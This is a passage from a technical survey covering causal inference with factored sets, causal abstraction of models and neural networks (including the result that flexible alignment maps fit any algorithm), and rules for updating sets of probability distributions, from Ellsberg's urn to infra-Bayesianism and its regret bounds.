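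The second condition is the fundamental theorem itself. Anyone who accepts it must also accept that "all zeros?" and "all ones?" are orthogonal, because they are independent in every product distribution. The uniqueness theorem therefore gives no independent reason to give up Garrabrant's verdict. It shows that someone who wants to keep the fundamental theorem has little freedom in choosing a generalization.

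The better argument for keeping the theorem is that the framework is intended for inferring time from data. Someone doing this sees only probabilities, and no data could reveal a connection between "all zeros?" and "all ones?". Mayer's definition also extends the two-bit inference to real numbers. Suppose X is the heat a room gets from the sun, Y is the heat it gets from a radiator, and their sum is independent of X. If this isn't a coincidence, X is before Y, as we would expect if a thermostat adjusts the radiator to the sunshine. The proof is the earlier one with the sum in place of equality. Garrabrant's verdict, however, is about which factors one needs to compute an answer. It may matter more for applications that don't involve probability, and Garrabrant said in the interview that many of the best parts of the framework aren't really about probability.

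### The price of a reference measure

On a finite set, the reference measure makes no difference, because one can choose a distribution that gives every element positive probability, so that only the empty set is null. With infinitely many factors, the reference measure excludes most product distributions. Suppose it makes all bits fair. Shizuo Kakutani's criterion implies that a product distribution in which bit n is 1 with probability p_n has the same null sets only if the numbers (p_n − ½)² have a finite sum. This excludes a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.51 on every toss. Its share of ones tends to 0.51, an event that has probability 0 for a fair coin. Using the biased coin as the reference measure instead would exclude the fair one.

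The order in time can also depend on the reference measure. With fair bits, the variable "all zeros?" has an empty history, so it is before every other variable. If bit n is instead 1 with probability 1/2^(n+1), the variable's history contains every bit, so it comes after each of them. On finite sets, the factorization alone determines the order.

Mayer uses an example to show that no single history can work for all reference measures. The example has two factors, each with a continuum of values, and a variable Z. For a large set of its values, Z leaves two possible values for each factor, and all four combinations remain possible. In the finite theory, this would make the factors orthogonal given Z. But Mayer arranges the four combinations so that a uniform reference measure gives them slightly unequal weights, for instance in the proportions 16 : 16 : 16 : 15. Given Z, the chance that both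 factors take the first of their two values is then 16/63, or about 0.254, while the product of the separate chances is (32/63)², or about 0.258. The factors are therefore dependent given Z, and the history of the first factor contains both factors.

If a reference measure gives probability ¼ to each of the four possibilities for one value of Z, the factors are independent given Z, and the history of the first factor contains only that factor. The same is true for every such value of Z, so a history that suited all these measures would have to contain only the first factor everywhere in this region. But under the uniform measure, the history must contain both factors almost everywhere in the region.

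Mayer conjectures that assigning histories to events instead of to individual worlds would make the reference measure unnecessary. Such a history would have to satisfy the fundamental theorem for all product distributions at once.

Mayer also leaves open how to extend the theory to continuous time. The theory allows any number of factors, even one for each moment in an interval, but they have to be independent, and in a process over time each state usually depends on earlier ones. Mayer expects the theory to extend to processes with separate steps, because one can change the probabilities for one step without changing those for the others. In a continuous process, the probabilities for different stretches of time depend on one another, and changing those for one stretch generally destroys the Markov property, which says that the future depends on the past only through the present.

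## When one causal model counts as an abstraction of another

Finite factored sets allow a variable and a coarser version of it in the same model. With structural causal models, people usually write a separate model for each level of detail, and then need to know whether two models describe the same system.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of 99 people voting on a proposal. A detailed model has a variable for each vote, one for the total, and one for each of two advertisements that the campaign may run. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the 99 votes with three group totals, and the overall total with a variable for which side won.

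A natural test is to run the first advertisement in both models, add up the votes in the detailed one, and check that both give the same probabilities for the group totals and the winner. But it isn't obvious which interventions to test. For example, we can make the third voter vote yes in the detailed model, but the coarse model has no corresponding intervention.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this test into a definition. A function τ translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, for instance by adding up votes. A second function, ω, translates each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an allowed intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if two calculations give the same probabilities for every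 allowed intervention i:

- carry out i in the detailed model and translate the outcome with τ;
- translate i into ω(i) and carry that out in the coarse model.

Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Some diet studies found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Suppose the risk is LDL minus HDL, and a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50. A diet that adds 20 to LDL raises the risk from 80 to 100, while one that adds 20 to HDL lowers it to 60. Both diets raise the total from 180 to 200, so "set total cholesterol to 200" has no single effect on risk, and no exact transformation leads to a model with only the total and the disease.

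Every allowed coarse intervention must also be the translation of some detailed one, and ω must preserve order. If one detailed intervention includes everything that another does, its translation must include everything that the other's translation does. Without this order requirement, the coarse model could describe an untouched system as one that somebody has changed. Suppose X₂ = −X₁ unless somebody intervenes, and the coarse model contains only the sum of the two. The sum is always 0 when nobody intervenes, but it varies when somebody sets X₂ to 0. One could then translate "do nothing" as "set the sum to 0" and "set X₂ to 0" as "do nothing", and all the probabilities would still match.

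Rubenstein and colleagues proved that several common simplifications are exact if one allows only suitable interventions. One can leave out variables that have no effects or that nobody intervenes on. One can also replace many inputs and outputs of a linear system with their averages if every input contributes the same total amount to the outputs. Otherwise, equal averages can have different effects, as with cholesterol. Some linear processes without loops also have an exact transformation to a model of their equilibrium, which may contain loops. The paper gives no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations.

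### A switch and a lamp

Beckers and Halpern showed that the definition is far too permissive, because any two models can be made to satisfy it, such as the vote and the greenhouse from the first section. We fix the noise so that each model has only one outcome, allow no intervention except doing nothing, and let τ send every possible state of the vote to the one night that occurs in the greenhouse. All the conditions hold, so the greenhouse is an exact transformation of the vote. The same argument makes the vote an exact transformation of the greenhouse.

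Beckers and Halpern's first repair is the *uniform transformation*. It requires that for every probability distribution of the detailed model's noise, some distribution of the coarse model's noise makes the two models match. This excludes matches that depend on special probabilities. It seems not to exclude their example of unrelated models, although they say it does. τ sends every vote to the same night, so one fixed setting of the greenhouse model's noise matches any distribution over votes.

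A uniform transformation can relate two models that have the same variables but differ in what causes what. In Beckers and Halpern's example, each model has two variables, which we can think of as a switch and a lamp that are each on or off. In the first model, noise determines the switch and the lamp copies it. In the second, separate noise determines each, so the switch has no effect on the lamp. The first model allows only interventions that set the switch, while the second allows only interventions that set both variables to on or both to off.

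Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω translate "turn the switch on" into "turn both on", and likewise for off. Turning the switch on in the first model leaves both on, and so does the translated intervention in the second model. This is true whatever the noise, so the second model is a uniform transformation of the first. Reversing ω makes the first a uniform transformation of the second.

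This example depends partly on requiring some intervention on the system. If no intervention were also an option, the second model could have the switch off and the lamp on, which never happens in the first, so the first would no longer be a transformation of the second. But the second would still be a transformation of the first, because its noise could happen to make the switch and lamp match. A model in which the switch has no effect on the lamp would then count as a faithful description of one in which it controls the lamp.

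### From τ-abstraction to constructive abstraction

The problem is that ω is chosen separately from τ. If τ changes nothing, "turn the switch on" should translate into itself. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. They apply τ to all the detailed states in which the variables being intervened on have their new values. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the translated intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation.

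For example, fixing every vote in the first group so that 20 are yes translates into setting that group's total to 20. Fixing only the third voter's vote at yes restricts the total to between 1 and 33. No coarse intervention does that, so fixing that one vote has no translation.

A *τ-abstraction* uses this derived ω and also requires τ to reach every state of the coarse model. The second condition excludes coarse models with states that correspond to nothing in the detailed one, so the greenhouse is not a τ-abstraction of the vote. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) includes the same condition in its definition of an exact transformation.

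In a *strong* abstraction, every intervention on the coarse model must be the translation of some detailed one, and the match must hold for every detailed intervention that has a translation. Some useful models fail this test. Suppose the detailed model gives an object's mass m, velocity v and height h, and the coarse one gives its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. If we set only the mass, every combination of energies is still possible, since v and h can be anything. The rule therefore translates this intervention into doing nothing, although doubling the mass doubles both energies. The coarse model is still a τ-abstraction if we allow only interventions that set all three variables.

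Finally, an abstraction is *constructive* if it is strong and each coarse variable depends on its own group of detailed variables, with no overlap between groups. The group totals can satisfy this condition, but the energies can't, because both energies depend on the mass.

| Detailed and coarse model | Exact | Uniform | τ-abstraction | Strong and constructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote and greenhouse, with every vote sent to one night | yes | yes | no | no |
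| Switch that controls a lamp, and switch that doesn't | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mass, velocity and height, and two energies (all three set at once) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Votes and group totals, with interventions on whole groups | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from minor technical conditions. They expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, but thought weaker notions would suit some applications better. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that constructive abstraction has the advantage of specifying where in the detailed model each coarse variable is located. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses a version of abstraction for groups of agents that also assigns separate sets of detailed variables to the coarse ones.

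### Neural networks and algorithms

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which is a list of numbers called activations. It is therefore a very large structural causal model, and setting some of its activations is an intervention. To find out how a network solves a task, one can write an algorithm as a small causal model and check whether it is an abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) bases its version of this method on constructive abstraction.

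Suppose a network receives four items and must answer yes if both the left pair and the right pair match, or if neither does. One algorithm first computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, and then compares L with R. To test whether a group of activations plays the role of L, we take one input where both pairs match, so the answer is yes, and a second where the left pair doesn't match. We run the network on the first input but give the group of activations the values they had on the second. The same swap in the algorithm changes L but not R, so the algorithm's answer becomes no, and the network's should too. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The algorithm may still be roughly right if the accuracy is below 100%,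 and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives graded versions of the definition of abstraction.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows us to translate a layer's activations before swapping anything. An *alignment map* φ, which must be one-to-one, converts the activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. We swap some of those coordinates and then convert the result back with the inverse of φ. Researchers usually learn φ from data and allow only rotations and reflections, because they hypothesize that networks encode variables along straight directions. The definition of abstraction doesn't require that restriction.

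If φ leaves the activations unchanged, each high-level variable again corresponds to a separate group of neurons. We can loosen this condition by letting φ be any rotation or any one-to-one function, and these two choices give very different results.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. This holds for swaps that use values the network itself can produce, which are the ones people test in practice. The theorem has five assumptions:

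1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, with no ties.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

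These are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, if the weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it usually holds.

In the proof, φ itself computes the algorithm's variables. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many activation patterns occur in a given layer, and each pattern identifies its input. So φ can use coordinates that each identify the input on their own, and therefore determine the value of any variable in the algorithm. A swap combines coordinates from two different inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run. The inverse of φ can send this combination to any unused activation pattern, and we choose one that makes the rest of the network give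 the algorithm's answer. Uncountably many patterns are suitable, so an unused one is always available.

In the example with two pairs, the combination contains the left pair from one input and everything else from the other. This is enough for the inverse of φ to look up the answer "no" and return activations that produce it, even if the network never computed L.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

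The theorem shows that such a lookup table exists, but not that anyone could learn one from data or that a learned φ would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of different complexity and measured their accuracy on swaps held out from training.

The network for the task with two pairs was small, with three layers of 16 neurons. When φ was limited to rotations, accuracy for L and R dropped substantially in the third layer, which one might take as evidence about where the network stores these variables. When φ was a reversible neural network, which is more flexible, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible φ gave over 80% accuracy.

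The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and computes everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The flexible φ exceeded 99% on its training data when trained on only 1,000 examples, but didn't get above 55% when trained on 1,280,000. The team concluded that φ was probably too small to fit such a complicated function, so the size of φ already acts as a hidden restriction in these experiments.

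The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm has a single inner variable, whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two largest of the four models learned the task. But with a flexible φ, the accuracy was 100% for the untrained versions of all four.

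In the largest model, a flexible φ with eight layers was nearly perfect at every training step tested, including the start, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Rotations came close to perfect only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption excludes networks that can't do the task. They also mean that 100% accuracy with a flexible φ is almost no evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

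### Restricting the map

One response is to restrict φ to rotations. The best evidence for this comes from a test in which Sutter and colleagues already knew which algorithm each network used, because they had trained small networks to use a particular one, with a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The task was to check whether the middle of three pairs matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm computes "left and middle" and "middle and right", then joins them with "or". The other computes "middle" and "left or right", then joins them with "and". With rotations, the algorithm the network had learned scored perfectly in the layer they had trained, and the other scored about 75% or 65%, depending on which the network had learned. With a flexible φ, the difference almost disappeared.

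This is a good result for rotations, but the training method had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons, where they are easy to find with a rotation. The result doesn't show that rotations work for networks that encode variables in another way. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings, including one of recurrent networks that store sequences.

Rotations can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can join directions that are causally unrelated in ordinary runs, so that swaps appear to have a causal effect. For example, suppose a network has to answer yes if a feature f is 1 and no if it is 0. Neuron a equals f but affects nothing later. Neuron b affects the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs. Neuron c also equals f. The network answers yes if 2b + c is greater than ½, so in ordinary runs c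 alone determines the answer.

A rotation can use a + b and a − b as coordinates, up to a change of scale. If we run the network with f = 0 and swap in the value of a + b from a run with f = 1, then a and b both become ½, so 2b + c is 1 and the answer changes to yes. In the opposite swap, b becomes −½, so 2b + c is 0 and the answer changes to no. The accuracy is 100%, as if a + b carried the feature to the output, but a + b has no effect on the output in ordinary runs. Whether this is a problem is disputed. *Parasite Features* reports a reply to an earlier version of this objection, that interventions using directions the network normally ignores are not inherently wrong. That seems right if the aim is to control the network, but not if it is to find out how the network normally works.

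*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) simplifies the network by replacing some of its mechanisms, then uses a fixed map that reads off the remaining activations instead of learning a map. A fixed map can't perform the algorithm's computation itself, but it also can't find variables that the network spreads across many neurons.

### New inputs and further assumptions

Another response is to require that φ also work on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main experiments, the new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, even a flexible φ failed on the untrained language model. On the fully trained model, it still scored perfectly, and rotations scored reasonably high. This suggests that φ's success on untrained networks came partly from memorizing names, and that testing on new names can distinguish a network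 that has learned a task from one that hasn't.

Such a test may still not identify the algorithm. In the experiment with three pairs, the flexible φ scored well on held-out inputs for both algorithms, although the network had been trained to use only one. Those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data, so a harder test might have distinguished the two algorithms. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examines which inputs an abstraction works for, not just its average accuracy. It groups inputs so that swaps within a group nearly always succeed, then trains a classifier to predict a new input's group. This helps locate failures, but there may be few to find if φ is too flexible.

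Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs a further assumption about how networks encode information. They recommend rotations when researchers have reason to believe that the features they seek are encoded linearly. Otherwise, researchers must trade the accuracy of φ against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this. Earlier researchers faced the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to read a variable off a network's activations, and never settled how complex a probe may be.

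The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar difficulty, arguing that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object performs almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss these arguments alongside a theorem by Sutter and colleagues. The theorem shows that requiring the right response to swaps doesn't rule out such trivial mappings if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Many people had expected that requiring the right causal structure and the right behaviour under changes would rule them out.

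## Updating a set of probability distributions

The greenhouse owner in the first section knew that frost had probability 0.2, and could update this probability by Bayes' rule after a low reading. Often people don't know enough to give an event a single probability. A *credal set* can then represent their beliefs. It is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it contains its limits) and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). A credal set with one member is equivalent to an ordinary probability distribution. Bayes' rule has several extensions to larger sets, and they can lead to opposite choices.

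### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball at random, so red has probability 1/3. If black has probability b, yellow has probability 2/3 − b, and b can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The credal set contains one distribution for each b.

Suppose a winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0. People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution explains both choices, because the first requires the probability of black to be less than 1/3 and the second requires it to be more. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments that Ellsberg's urns inspired.

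Both choices make sense for an agent that picks the option with the best worst-case expected utility. Red has probability 1/3 whatever b is, while black could have probability 0. "Black or yellow" has probability 2/3 whatever b is, while "red or yellow" has only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived this rule from conditions on preferences. In standard expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option pays the same whatever happens. They also require a mixture of two options to be at least as good as either if the agent is indifferent between them. In the urn example, betting on black and betting on yellow each have a worst case of 0, but staking half on each has a worst case of 1/3.

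Together with some standard conditions, these imply that the agent maximizes worst-case expected utility for some credal set, and that only one credal set fits its preferences. But the theorem covers only choices made at a single moment, so it doesn't determine how the set should change when evidence arrives.

### Three ways to update

Economists have proposed at least three kinds of rule.

- *Full Bayesian updating* applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set.
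- *Maximum likelihood updating* keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, and applies Bayes' rule to those.
- *Dynamically consistent updating* applies Bayes' rule to a subset chosen so that the plan that was best beforehand is still best afterwards.

If the set has one member, all three are Bayes' rule, so they are rival generalizations in the first section's sense.

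*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) compares update rules on two games based on Ellsberg's urn. In both games, a ball is drawn and the agent learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black. If it is, the agent receives a fixed payoff, which is 0 in the first game and 1 in the second.

Before the draw, planning to bet on red in the first game has a worst case of 1/3, and planning to bet on black has a worst case of 0. In the second game, planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", with a worst case of 1/3, and planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", with a worst case of 2/3. So the best plan is to bet on red in the first game and black in the second.

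Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. By Bayes' rule, the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Under full Bayesian updating, red has the better worst case in both games, so the agent abandons its plan in the second game. (If it could also toss a coin to choose between the two bets, it would prefer that, because the worst case would be ½, and it would still abandon the plan.) Maximum likelihood updating keeps only b = 2/3, the distribution with no yellow balls. Black then has probability 2/3, so the agent bets on black in both games and abandons its plan in the first.

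An agent that foresees its own switch has a reason to avoid information. In the second game, full Bayesian updating leads it to bet on red, which has a worst case of 1/3 when judged beforehand. Committing to black without learning anything would have a worst case of 2/3, so the agent would give up as much as a third of the prize to stay ignorant.

Hanany and Klibanoff's consistent rules avoid this by keeping different distributions in the two games. In the first game, the agent can keep those that make red at least as probable as black, and in the second, those that make black at least as probable as red. Keeping only b = 1/3 would also work in both games, since it makes the agent indifferent between the bets, but it fails if we add a third option that pays 0.6 if the ball is red or black. This option's worst case beforehand is 0.2 in the first game and 0.6 in the second, so neither plan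 changes. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the option pays 0.6 for certain. To stick to its plan, the agent may then keep only distributions that now give red a probability of at least 0.6 in the first game, and black at least 0.6 in the second. No distribution does both, so the update has to depend on the game.

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a consistent rule always exists if every distribution in the set gives the evidence positive probability. They also show that no rule that produces another credal set works in general if the update must preserve the ranking of all available options with the same payoff on the excluded outcomes, not just keep the best option ranked first. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, they extend their approach to several alternatives to the worst-case rule.

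Full Bayesian updating can also prevent an agent from learning. Suppose the agent draws many balls from the urn, returning each one, and starts with every possible distribution over the number of black balls. One of these distributions assigns probability 1 to there being exactly one black ball, and another assigns probability 1 to there being 59. Any sample containing both black and yellow balls is consistent with both distributions, so even after a million draws the probability of black on the next draw still ranges from 1/90 to 59/90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses this problem under the name belief inertia. Maximum likelihood updating instead makes the agent overconfident, because after a single black ball the agent is certain that all 60 unknown balls are black.

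Philosophers still disagree about the basic rule for updating a set of probability distributions. A compromise called Alpha Cut keeps the distributions that gave the evidence at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability any distribution in the set gave it. *Ambiguity Coherence and Performance* (2025) compares Alpha Cut with full Bayesian updating and a third approach, Calibration, and concludes that there are more promising alternatives.

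### Remembering the excluded payoff

With a single distribution, updating by Bayes' rule never makes the agent change its plan. Each plan's expected payoff has a part from yellow and a part from the other colours. The yellow part is the same for both plans, so the agent can ignore it when comparing them. With a credal set, the yellow part is still the same for both plans, but it varies with the distribution. Ignoring it can therefore change which distribution is the worst case, and so which plan the agent chooses.

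One solution is to keep counting the expected payoff from yellow after the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The agent replaces each distribution with a pair. The first component is the distribution's probabilities for red and black, 1/3 and b, without rescaling them to add up to 1. The second is a constant, the expected payoff from yellow, which is 2/3 − b in the second game. Betting on red in that game is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, with a worst case of 1/3. Betting on black is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, so the agent bets on black as planned. In the first game the constant is 0, and the agent bets on red as planned.

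These totals are the same as before the draw, so the ranking of all the options is unchanged. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility result doesn't apply, because a set of pairs is not a credal set.

The agent gives up *consequentialism*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the two games offer the same bets on the same urn, but the agent bets differently in each because of a payoff it can no longer get. No other rule could avoid this without making the agent break one of its plans, because Ellsberg's preferences require different plans for the two games and consequentialism requires the same bet in both.

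| What the agent keeps | Bet in the first game (plan: red) | Bet in the second game (plan: black) | Ignores the excluded payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every distribution | red | red | yes |
| The best predictors of the evidence | black | black | yes |
| Distributions that support the plan | red | black | no |
| Every distribution, paired with a constant | red | black | no |

One can also keep both consistency and consequentialism by restricting the credal sets. In a 2003 model by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, any probability the set allows for "not yellow" must be combinable with any probability it allows for red given "not yellow". Each can be 1 in the urn, so the set would have to include a distribution on which the ball is certainly red, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are. "Black or yellow" would then have a worst case of 0, and the agent would no longer prefer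 it, so the model gives up the test example that motivated credal sets.

### Is the preference rational at all?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, take these difficulties as a reason to reject Ellsberg's preferences as irrational. They argue that accepting these preferences leads to behaviour most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. In the urn example, an agent that updates every distribution would pay not to learn the colour, and one that remembers the excluded payoff lets a lost prize influence its next bet. They also object that the sets in these theories have little to do with what economists mean by beliefs, because there is no useful way to update them. They explain Ellsberg's choices by arguing that people learn to distrust bets whose odds somebody could manipulate, and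 misapply this habit to the urn.

Marciano Siniscalchi's reply in the same journal issue, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, argued that the strange behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. The urn example supports this reply, since each rule gives up one identifiable principle. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules also show that an agent can update without reversals, although the objection about sunk costs still applies to an agent that uses them.

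*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defends the worst-case rule by separating two standards. One option is objectively better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and subjectively better if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high. In the urn example, neither a bet on red nor a bet on black is objectively better, because b could be above or below 1/3. The agent still has to bet, and the worst-case rule is a way to decide. This is a reasonable defence of the choice before the draw, but it doesn't help with updating.

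In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley with exposing real weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel used sets of distributions for a different reason. They wanted a theory of agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. The standard guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses is true. An agent in the real world can hardly satisfy this assumption, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps more powerful agents, so the agent couldn't compute an exact description of it.

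*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of how a false assumption can mislead a learner forever. A coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. The learner assumes the flips are independent with an unknown bias, and at first considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, just before a run of tails twice as long.

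A credal set can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the hypothesis "every other flip is heads" is the set of all distributions for which this is true. An agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and rely on it without a theory of the remaining flips.

The same article describes a predictor called Omega, who asks one of two yes-no questions. Each has the answer "yes" with probability ½. The opponent can decline to answer, or can bet on an answer, gaining $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of the answers expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega asks a question the opponent will get wrong whenever there is one, which happens with probability ¾, so the average result is a loss of 47.5 cents. An agent whose credal set includes every way of choosing the question declines to bet,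 because betting has an expected loss in the worst case. A Bayesian who suspected Omega would decline too, so the example counts more against leaving the predictor out of one's hypotheses than against Bayesianism in general. The article responds that an agent can't have a perfect model of someone who has a perfect model of it.

A commenter on the article questioned whether a learner has to be able to compute its hypotheses. In the commenter's example, an unknown function labels each network of points with the size of either the largest group in which every pair is connected or the largest group in which no pair is. Both sizes are hard to compute in general, but the label of a single fully connected network identifies the function. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a learnable class is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

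Kosoy and Appel first tried sets of environments, but could find no good way to update them. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel published under the name Diffractor, lists dynamic consistency among the requirements for an update. The theory meets it by building the pairs from the urn into the definition of a belief. An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set of pairs, each consisting of a measure, whose total need not be 1, and a constant. The value of an option is the lowest total, over all the pairs, of its expected payoff under the measure plus the constant. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the set must satisfy two further conditions:

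- A certain payoff of 0 has value 0, and a certain payoff of 1 has value 1.
- The set contains every pair that never gives a lower total than one of its members.

Adding the pairs that the second condition requires never changes a worst case. It ensures that two different infradistributions always assign different values to some option, so that each belief has only one representation. (For this purpose the definition also allows measures with some negative values.)

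To update, the agent removes the excluded outcomes from each measure, adds their expected payoff to the constant, and rescales to restore the first condition. Rescaling never changes which option is best. The agent doesn't need to rescale in the second urn game. In the first, a payoff of 1 on both red and black has a worst case of 1/3, so the agent multiplies everything by 3.

The dependence on excluded branches looked like a drawback in the urn example, but it helps with problems in which others predict the agent's policy, which Kosoy and Appel also wanted infra-Bayesianism to handle. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for 1 dollar. After heads, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that considers only what can still happen refuses to pay after tails, so it never receives the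 100 dollars. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 49.50 dollars on average. Whether remembering excluded payoffs is a defect or an advantage therefore depends on the application.

### Regret bounds

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses regret to measure how well an agent learns with such hypotheses. The agent acts for T rounds, and each hypothesis assigns a credal set over outcomes to each action. In each round, nature may choose any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for the chosen action, and this choice may depend on everything that happened earlier. The *regret* is the difference between what an agent that knew the true hypothesis could guarantee and what the learner earns on average.

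For example, if the true hypothesis is that one slot machine pays at least 0.7 on average and the other could pay anything, the learner should earn about 0.7 per round. Missing a payoff of 0.9 that happened to be available on the second machine doesn't count as regret. This standard is weaker than comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight, but under that comparison, the unavoidable regret in some many-step problems grows exponentially with the number of steps.

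Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, so that the regret per round goes to zero. Their test for learnability uses a number that measures, roughly, how much the agent can lose under hypotheses that it can't yet distinguish from its current estimate. This number depends on ε, the size of the differences the agent can't yet detect. If the number shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate well enough, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, the class isn't learnable. The exact rates remain uncertain because the upper and lower bounds on regret can differ. If the number shrinks like √ε, for instance, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4), apart from the effect of estimation, and the lower bound grows like T^(1/2).

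The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each bettor represents a hypothesis and bets against the market's probabilities when they lie outside that hypothesis's credal sets. The algorithm sets the probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the market kept contradicting a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would eventually own more than the total, which is impossible. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Without it, the market could keep predicting 0.9 for a machine that pays 0.8, because that is consistent with the true hypothesis that the machine pays at least 0.7.

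Using this method, Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds of order √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for two kinds of problem. In robust linear bandits, the hypotheses are linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes. Kosoy had already proved a √T bound there, but the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, whereas the old one grew with its square. In robust reinforcement learning, the agent moves through finitely many states in each round, and the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, although the other factors in the bounds also differ.

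These results are good evidence that credal sets make workable hypotheses, but they don't test the update with pairs. The agent chooses its whole policy for a round in advance, so it never has to revise it halfway through, and the hypotheses are credal sets without constants.

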